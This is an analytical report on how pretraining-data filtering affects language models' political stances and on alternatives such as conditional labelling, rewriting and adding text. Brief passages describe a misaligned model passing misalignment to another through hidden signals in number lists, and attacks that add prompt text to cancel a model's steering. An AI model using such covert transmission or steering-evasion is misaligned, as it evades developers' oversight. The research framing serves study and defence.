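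The models' stances closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. Both sets of stances tended to favour welfare, environmental protection and a liberal society, and to oppose free-market policies and restrictions on migration. Foreign policy was an exception. The statements on foreign policy were mostly about the European Union, while the pretraining documents covered subjects such as the war in Ukraine and detention at Guantanamo.

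### Why the correlation does not show what filters did

Each correlation compares only eight pairs of numbers, one for each policy area, and the corpora are so alike that nearly any of them would match. The stances in the Pile and Dolma have a correlation of 0.99 with each other. OLMo 2's base model has a correlation of 0.88 with Dolma, which it was trained on. When two corpora are this similar, a model that matches one has to match the other:

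r(model, Pile) ≥ 0.88 × 0.99 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.99²)) ≈ 0.80

OLMo 2 must therefore have a correlation of at least about 0.80 with a corpus it was not trained on, while Pythia's correlation with the Pile, which it was trained on, is only 0.63. Ceron and colleagues reasonably attribute such low figures to the base models' inconsistent answers. But then the correlation partly measures how consistently a model answers, and it can't show which corpus gave a model its views. The researchers also say that it does not establish cause and effect.

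They also conclude from the similarity of the three corpora that filtering does little to distort the web's political content. This counts against the critics, because developers built the corpora in different ways and the political content still came out nearly the same. However, all three corpora were filtered. If every filter removed the same kind of writing, the corpora would resemble one another but differ from the web.

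The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between Dolma and Dolmino, which is more strictly filtered for quality. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents hardly changed, from 2.8 in Dolma to 3.1 in Dolmino, but the sources on the right changed more. Among the largest sources, news outlets supplied 7% of right-leaning documents in Dolma and 1% in Dolmino, where the most prominent right-leaning sources after ordinary blogs included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites. On the left, the news outlets' share rose from 11% to 14%. Dolmino also mixes its sources differently, so the filter may not be responsible. If it is, a model trained on filtered data could learn conservatism mainly from its less mainstream advocates, even when the ratio of left to right hardly changes.

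Filters probably also affect rare views more than the overall balance between left and right. Suppose a filter removes 10% of right-leaning documents and only 5% of left-leaning ones. This is unfair, but it would raise Dolma's left-to-right ratio only from 2.8 to about 3. Now suppose that 300 documents in a corpus argue for seizing large estates and giving the land to peasants, and a filter removes 270 of them as radical. The model would learn about this view mostly from its opponents. It might describe the policy accurately but be unable to give its supporters' reasons for it.

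Researchers could test this directly, though no one appears to have published such an experiment. They would first measure the political content of a raw crawl before and after filtering. They would then train one model on the raw text, another on the filtered text, and a third on the raw text with the same number of documents removed at random, since losing text can change a model whatever the text is about. They would measure each model's stances, ask it to argue for views near the filter's boundary, and have people who hold those views judge the arguments. Finally, they would give all the models the same post-training and repeat the tests.

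### Three old boundaries

The lasting danger is easier to judge where public opinion has since changed. In 1850 many respectable Americans considered abolitionists dangerous agitators. Southern states punished people for circulating antislavery writing, and the House of Representatives had earlier refused for eight years to discuss antislavery petitions. A toxicity classifier trained on the ratings of white newspaper readers of that time would probably have kept a courteous legal defence of slavery but removed Frederick Douglass's 1852 speech, which called America's celebration of liberty a "hollow mockery".

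Homosexual acts were a crime in every American state in 1950. In 1954 the Los Angeles postmaster refused to deliver an issue of *ONE*, a magazine for gay readers, because he considered it obscene, and the Supreme Court did not overrule him until 1958. A developer in those years could have removed the magazine with a pornography filter without intending to take a political side. Much more recently, C4's word list similarly removed harmless pages about same-sex marriage.

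The boundary moved faster for COVID-19. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories" suggesting the virus did not have a natural origin. In 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, then stopped after several months. The origin of the virus is still disputed. A misinformation filter that followed the judgement of 2020 could have removed serious arguments for a laboratory accident along with the plainly false claim that 5G phone masts cause the disease.

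These examples support the critics, but they are not a fair sample, because people remember the cases where the censors were wrong. The US Post Office also stopped advertisements for fraudulent cures, and hardly anyone regrets it. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of what past authorities suppressed and count how much of it we would now want in a model's training data.

The examples also differ in how long the mistake lasted. A developer who trained a model in 2020 could have corrected the filter for the next model a year or two later, but one in 1850 would have had to wait much longer for public opinion to change, with little reason to suspect a problem in the meantime.

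### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained models only on old text, which is like filtering extremely strictly by date. *Time Machine Experiments* describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists others with cutoffs as early as 1875.

That paper measures how well each model predicts text in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Talkie's base model scores 1.14 on text from before its cutoff and 1.61 on later text, an increase of 41%. TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, goes from 1.24 to 1.60. A Llama model with a 2023 cutoff has almost the same percentage increase as Talkie, so current models also predict text written after their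 cutoffs less well. These figures reflect changes in both language and events, and don't measure moral or political views.

Models trained only on old text show that leaving text out of pretraining has effects that instructions can't easily reproduce. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting alone did not get leading models to write convincingly as people of an earlier time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it learned later. But old-text models are trained on no later text at all, whereas an ordinary filter removes a few per cent of the text and leaves many discussions of the same ideas.

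The missing experiment could begin cheaply with small models trained on historical text. Researchers trained one such model, GPT-1914, on books published between 1880 and 1914, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* estimates that the computing might have cost $1,440 at commercial rates. A team could train two models like it, one with the reformers' writing and one without, and compare how well each explains the reformers' case. Models this small write poorly, though, so the result might not hold for a modern chatbot.

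### Does post-training overwrite the change?

Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 2's political stances kept much the same direction after post-training and became more consistent. They take this as a sign that pretraining is the main influence on those stances. But the post-training data leaned even further left than the pretraining data, although little of it was political. Both stages may have shifted the model in the same direction, so the result doesn't show which had more effect. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of the two stages.

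Other evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, post-training removed most of the preference for one company over another. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, some of the effect of filtering remained after post-training. Neither experiment involved filtering political opinions.

Post-training can also leave partisan associations inside a model that appears neutral. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used material from the US Congress to find a direction corresponding to partisan identity in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model. Amplifying or removing this direction while the model wrote sometimes reversed the position it took, and also led it to invent authorities. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training leaves such partisan structure intact. But a model needs some representation of partisanship to predict how a Democrat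 and a Republican would vote on a bill. These associations could also come from unfiltered political writing, so they are not evidence of what a filter did.

A government or company that wants a chatbot to express particular opinions will probably find it easier to use post-training or written instructions than to filter a whole corpus, which is a good reason to doubt that filters are the main source of a chatbot's stated opinions. Filtering could still narrow the range of views a chatbot can explain. Training a model to present both sides of a dispute helps only if it has learned what each side would say, or can look it up.

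### How one model's judgements reach the next

Developers increasingly use existing models to filter training data for new ones. Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer on labels from GPT-4o, so what it classes as harmful depends on GPT-4o's training and the labelling instructions they wrote. If GPT-4o wrongly labels a political view as harmful, HarmFormer can learn the same mistake and apply it to millions of pages. Feng and colleagues found some evidence that political leanings can affect such judgements. When they used their models to detect hate speech, the versions trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hatred of minorities, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognising hatred of men and white people.

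A filter meant to make a model less political could have the same problem. Ceron and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce bias by removing heavily politicised text before pretraining. Suppose a developer used the team's Llama classifier and deleted everything it labelled left or right. In the test on news articles, the classifier mistook 32% of left-leaning articles and 28% of right-leaning ones for neutral, so those would remain. With the same error rates on Dolma, the filter would greatly reduce the amount of political text, but the ratio of left to right would rise from 2.8 to about 3.1. The filter would also delete a fifth of neutral news articles, if they resembled those in the test.

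Models can also pass on their tendencies through the text they write. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model passed on its misalignment to another model through lists of numbers. This generally worked only when both models had the same or a very similar starting point, so the effect may not spread easily between companies. Ordinary text can carry opinions more directly. Graf and colleagues planted promotional claims in text, and most of the claims remained after a model rewrote it.

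Talkie's developers avoided using software built on modern language models to turn scanned pages into text because, as *Time Machine Experiments* explains, it can insert present-day facts into old documents. Such software could also distort opinions, for example by softening an old pamphlet's argument while cleaning up the text.

Whether these effects accumulate depends on how much human writing developers continue to use. Suppose that 1% of human writing expresses an unpopular view and that every new filter removes half of it. If developers start from fresh human writing each time, the view makes up about 0.5% of every corpus, and the loss does not grow. Now suppose that half of the raw text comes from the previous model, which expresses the view as often as it appeared in its own training data. The share s then settles at

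s = ½ × (½ × 1% + ½ × s), which gives s ≈ 0.33%

The view becomes rarer but does not disappear. It would halve with each generation and approach zero only if all the text came from earlier models. (The numbers are invented, and a real model would not reproduce its training data so exactly.)

A developer can usually correct a filtering mistake at the next training run, as defenders of filtering say. But the correction doesn't reach models people have already downloaded, and it may come too late to recover web pages that have since disappeared. Someone also has to notice the mistake, which is harder if the developer keeps no record of what the filter removed and checks the results with a model that would miss the same mistake.

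## What developers can do instead of deleting text

A developer who finds a racist pamphlet in the training data can label it, rewrite it, or add other text to counter it, instead of deleting it or training on it unchanged. Each option still requires a value judgement.

| Option | What the model trains on | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Everything except the pamphlet | Which texts to remove |
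| Label | The pamphlet, marked as bad | Which texts get the mark |
| Rewrite | A new version of the pamphlet | Which texts to rewrite, and what the new version should teach |
| Add | The pamphlet and some new text | What the new text should favour, and how much to add |

### Labelling

Conditional training keeps the whole corpus and puts a label in front of each passage. A classifier chooses the labels, and the model learns to predict text that follows each one. Two lines of training text might look like this:

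- GOOD The family that moved in next door is friendly.
- BAD The family that moved in next door is dangerous.

After training, the developer puts the good label in front of every prompt, and the model continues as passages with that label usually do.

Labelling text as bad can have the same effect on a model's output as filtering it out. In the earlier example of a hundred documents about new neighbours, the filter removed nine of the ten with "dangerous" and six with "friendly" that contained swear words. Suppose the developer labels those 15 documents as bad instead of removing them, and the model learns the frequencies exactly.

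| Next word | After the good label | After the bad label | With no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 63.5% | 40% | 60% |
| quiet | 35.3% | 0% | 30% |
| dangerous | 1.2% | 60% | 10% |

After the good label, the probabilities match the filtered model's, but this model has also learned from the other 15 documents. Without a label, it has to infer from the context which kind of text it is continuing, and on average it returns to the original 10%.

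The classifier still gives the six friendly documents with swear words the bad label. Labelling keeps people's writing in the training data, which answers the objection that filters erase it, but it doesn't correct the classifier's biases. A model trained this way might understand African American English better than a filtered model does, but still avoid using it because of the bad label.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested conditional training on models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They used the toxicity classifier Detoxify to score every sentence in 1.95 million documents. The models' output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering gave the second-lowest score but, unlike conditional training, made the model worse at predicting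 the last word of a passage. Using labels only for the last half or the last tenth of training reduced toxicity less. Detoxify also scored the output, so the test would miss any toxicity that Detoxify fails to detect.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used ordinary sentences as labels, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled most of the passages that Perspective scored as clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and left about 65% of the corpus unlabelled. With a non-toxic label in the prompt, their models were 61% less likely than unfiltered ones to write anything toxic in 25 attempts. Filtering reduced the likelihood by only 17%. For a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% with labels and 19.6% with filtering.

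Most of the benefit depended on the label in the prompt, which accounted for about 54 percentage points of the reduction. Without it, the labelled models apparently did worse than the filtered ones. The comparison also favours labelling, because only the labelled models had an instruction to be non-toxic. A fairer test would have put the same sentence in the filtered models' prompts.

The filtered models were surprisingly good at detecting offensive text, and improved slightly more than the labelled ones in the main experiments. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the toxic passages with harmless ones, so these models trained on as much text as the others. When the researchers deleted whole documents without replacing them, detection got 8% worse. Some of the harm that other researchers attribute to filtering may come from training on less text.

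One example shows how little a toxicity label controls. Models were given the start of a sentence about a woman's "own assertion that all African-Americans" and had to finish it. An ordinary model wrote that they are lazy and should live in public housing. A model trained with toxicity labels, given the non-toxic label, wrote that those in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals when it comes to voting rights". That is polite but badly misleading about American history. A label for rudeness can't be expected to remove a false or fanatical belief. Anyone who controls the prompt can also ask for toxic text by using the toxic label.

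Developers can label pages by source without rating them for toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address before its text, then leaving the addresses out at the end of training so that the model can work without them. A suitable address in the prompt can then reduce harmful output. Someone still has to choose that address, which is much like choosing Wikipedia as the standard for a quality filter. The paper does not examine how the method interacts with post-training.

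A pair of labels also commits the developer to one definition of good before training begins. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by replacing the two labels with 844 features that describe the content of each passage. Their three-billion-parameter model receives these features through a separate channel that prompt text can't directly change. A user can then steer the model towards or away from a concept without anyone deciding in advance whether it is good.

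The team tested whether an attacker could cancel the steering by adding text to the prompt. Against text found by an automated search, their model kept 92% of its steering effect, while two stronger models steered by written instructions kept 26% and 19%. A model closer to theirs in size and training, which they had trained to follow steering instructions, kept 85%. A more persistent attacker cancelled the steering for 2 of 37 concepts in their model and 21 of 47 in this similar model.

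Castillo and colleagues did not test ideologies. Their method moves the value judgement from whoever prepares the data to whoever controls the channel, who could be a fanatic. If that person steered the model towards a doctrine, users might find it unusually hard to argue the model out of it. Labelling a corpus that the model reads only once would also take about half as much computing as the pretraining itself.

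### Rewriting

Developers can rewrite a harmful page, aiming to keep its information while changing how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined rewriting with labels and new text to train models with 1.7 billion parameters.

They first scored each document for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, which they used to train a small classifier. They then scored each document with both the classifier and a larger language model given the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini, and took the higher score to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

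The instructions contain many debatable judgements. A page can score 1 for the word "damn" and 2 for a brief mention of political or religious beliefs. "Extremist beliefs" and conspiracy theories score 4. So does the worked example, a person who wants to overthrow the government because "they are all corrupt and don't care about us", although a dissident living under a dictatorship could write the same thing.

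Next, a language model rewrote the documents that scored from 1 to 3 in formats such as textbook chapters, podcasts for schoolchildren and conversations between parents and children. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read out of context.

One example is a rewrite of a web page about a postcard of three Black men lynched in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. Such postcards were popular souvenirs, according to the page. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that "some people in our country did very hurtful things to others". The published part mentions racism but leaves out the place, the date and the souvenirs. The souvenirs are perhaps the most important detail for understanding fanaticism, because they show that ordinary people bought and kept pictures of the murders.

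The team rewrote pages that scored 4 or 5 as dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into moral education articles. This process removes a manifesto's argument almost as completely as deleting the manifesto would. The model learns that it should refuse certain requests, but not how the manifesto leads a reader from a grievance to hatred.

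In the last part of the recipe, developers keep unsafe passages and scatter a special warning marker through them. When the finished model writes, a search program compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

Maini and colleagues tested each part by giving the models ordinary post-training, including safety examples, and then training them further on school mathematics problems. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the material is harmless. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

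| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model five points worse than no filtering, while the full recipe made it about 30 points better. The filtered model averaged 42.7% on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.8% without filtering, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it.

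In their own figures, moral education brought the smallest gain, 5.1 points, though they also write that it brought the largest. The markers brought the largest gain, 11.6 points, though part of it probably comes from the search program. The order of the additions also affects these gains, because each addition had less left to improve than the one before. Markers used only in post-training left the success rate at about 30%.

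*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, again found that training only on safe text gave the least safe base models. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and received the rewritten text and refusals after that. With the search program, starting the full recipe immediately worked better. The follow-up used the same datasets and model size, so it is not independent confirmation.

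Both papers measured whether models comply with harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or violence, not whether they favour a doctrine. Rewriting might help against fanatical doctrines if, as in McGuire's experiments on persuasion, the new version states the doctrine's best argument and answers it, rather than only warning that the idea is sensitive.

Rewriting also involves more value judgements than deletion, because the developer decides what the replacement should teach. The lynching example is easy to defend, but people would find it much harder to agree on how to rewrite a pamphlet on abortion or land reform. Maini and colleagues at least publish their instructions and rewritten text, so critics can point to the sentences they object to.

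### Adding text

Adding documents about well-behaved AI did more than filtering in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried the same approach with compassion for animals, a value that many people don't share.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write about 2,500 documents in forms such as institutional reports. A template varied the subject and the institution, but every document linked concern for animals with good results and with being a helpful AI assistant. None of the documents told the reader to care about animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

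They then asked both models 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and urban planning, and Gemini judged the answers. Finally, they gave both models ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but most of the advantage disappeared after training on 2,500 unrelated examples. After 5,000, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The second model's score rose during this training even though none of it was about animals, so the test probably also measures how well a model answers questions in general.

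The comparison doesn't show that documents teach values better than questions and answers do, because the model trained on documents received about 27 times as much text about compassion (about 5.12 million tokens, compared with 0.19 million). Gemini also both wrote the documents and judged the answers, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not checked its judgements against those of human experts.

The effect faded much faster than in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest this may be because they added their documents after the model's post-training. Their method was also cheaper and changed only a small set of added parameters. Developers who want a value to last may need to add it during pretraining or keep reinforcing it later.

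In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further training. Adding text can therefore change a model in unintended ways. Most people would welcome this change, but documents promoting national loyalty, for example, might make a model less sympathetic to foreigners.

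Adding text can be a more open way to set a model's values than deleting it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have published their documents, so a cattle farmer can read them and object, but someone reading a finished corpus can't see what the developer deleted. Adding text can also preserve unpopular views. If a filter has removed most of the writing in favour of land reform, a developer could repeat the surviving documents or ask supporters to write new ones.

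However, adding text is transparent only if the developer publishes what was added. Graf and colleagues changed a base model's preferences with very little promotional text, and outsiders would struggle to find so little in an unpublished corpus. Even published text can mislead. The animal documents attribute research findings to institutions that the template picked from a list, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh found such appeals to authority especially effective. A developer could argue for compassion without inventing evidence, though this might not work as well.

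Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the same technique can instil undesirable values. They call on developers to disclose what they change in pretraining data and to involve a range of people in choosing the values. Similar rules would also help when developers filter data.

### Publishing what a filter removes

Maini and colleagues propose that every new dataset come with a safety report card. It would show how the documents' safety scores are distributed and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear. A buyer could see that one corpus contains more violent text than another, but not whose writing a filter had removed. Like other word lists, the phrase counts also ignore context, and "mob lynching" appears in histories as well as in threats.

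Developers could publish fuller reports that include the filter, its threshold, and the percentage of text it removed from each dialect, region, subject and political viewpoint. This would answer the complaint that outsiders can't inspect developers' choices, and would show whether the filter's mistakes fall mostly on one group.

Developers would need to search specifically for documents that express rare views. If a view appears in one document in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 documents will contain only about ten examples, which is too few to tell whether the filter removes 5% of such documents or 20%. The tools that sort text by dialect or viewpoint also make many mistakes, so people would have to check some of the results by hand.

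Disclosing a filter and its removal rates wouldn't settle what rate is fair. If a filter removes twice as many documents from one party's supporters as from another's, it may be biased, or the first party's supporters may have written more threats. Publishing a filter also helps propagandists, who can revise a text until it passes. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the removal rates and showing the exact filter only to auditors.

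### Keeping the removed text

Developers could follow the makers of the C4 dataset and keep the text their filters remove, along with the reason for each removal. A filtering mistake would then not become permanent when the original web pages disappear. If opinion about a subject changed, developers could restore the text for the next model. Researchers could also compare matched models trained with and without the removed text.

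An archive would contain private information, copyrighted work and terrorist manuals, so the developer could not make it public. Somebody would have to decide which researchers get access, and the developer might prefer those unlikely to embarrass it. An independent library or university could run the archive instead, though it would face many of the same legal problems.

### Choosing raters with different politics

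To keep a classifier from learning one group's prejudices, developers could recruit raters from across the political spectrum and publish how each group voted. They would then know whether nearly everyone considers a document extremist or only its political opponents do.

Developers would still need a rule for combining the votes. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters, and 80% of the left-leaning raters and 20% of the right-leaning raters want to remove a pamphlet. The overall vote is tied. If removal requires a majority in both groups, the pamphlet stays. This rule protects contested opinions, but it also protects a fanatical movement that has won over one side. If removal requires a majority in only one group, developers would remove the pamphlet, along with a lot of ordinary partisan writing.

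A balanced panel represents only the opinions of its own time and country. In 1850 a panel drawn equally from the two main American parties might well have agreed that abolitionists were dangerous. Raters also need clear instructions and enough context. A politically balanced panel could still give conflicting reasons, like those of the two students in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, if the raters were unsure what the filter was for.

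### Releasing more than one model

A developer could also release several models that differ only in their filters. Users who dislike one set of boundaries could choose another, and researchers could measure each filter's effect. This most directly answers the objection that one company's judgement shapes what everybody's chatbot can say.

Offering users a choice of models trained with different filters is expensive, because each filter requires a new pretraining run. Conditional training could offer some of the same choice within a single model, although everyone would still depend on the developer's labels. Most users would probably keep the default, so the default would still matter a great deal.

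The least filtered model would also be available to people who want to use it for propaganda or violence. The developer could apply the same strict filter for attack instructions to every version and vary only the filters for opinion, rudeness and quality. Few people would call leaving out attack instructions political censorship. Users with different politics might still choose different models and hear fewer opposing arguments, which would do little to prevent fanaticism.
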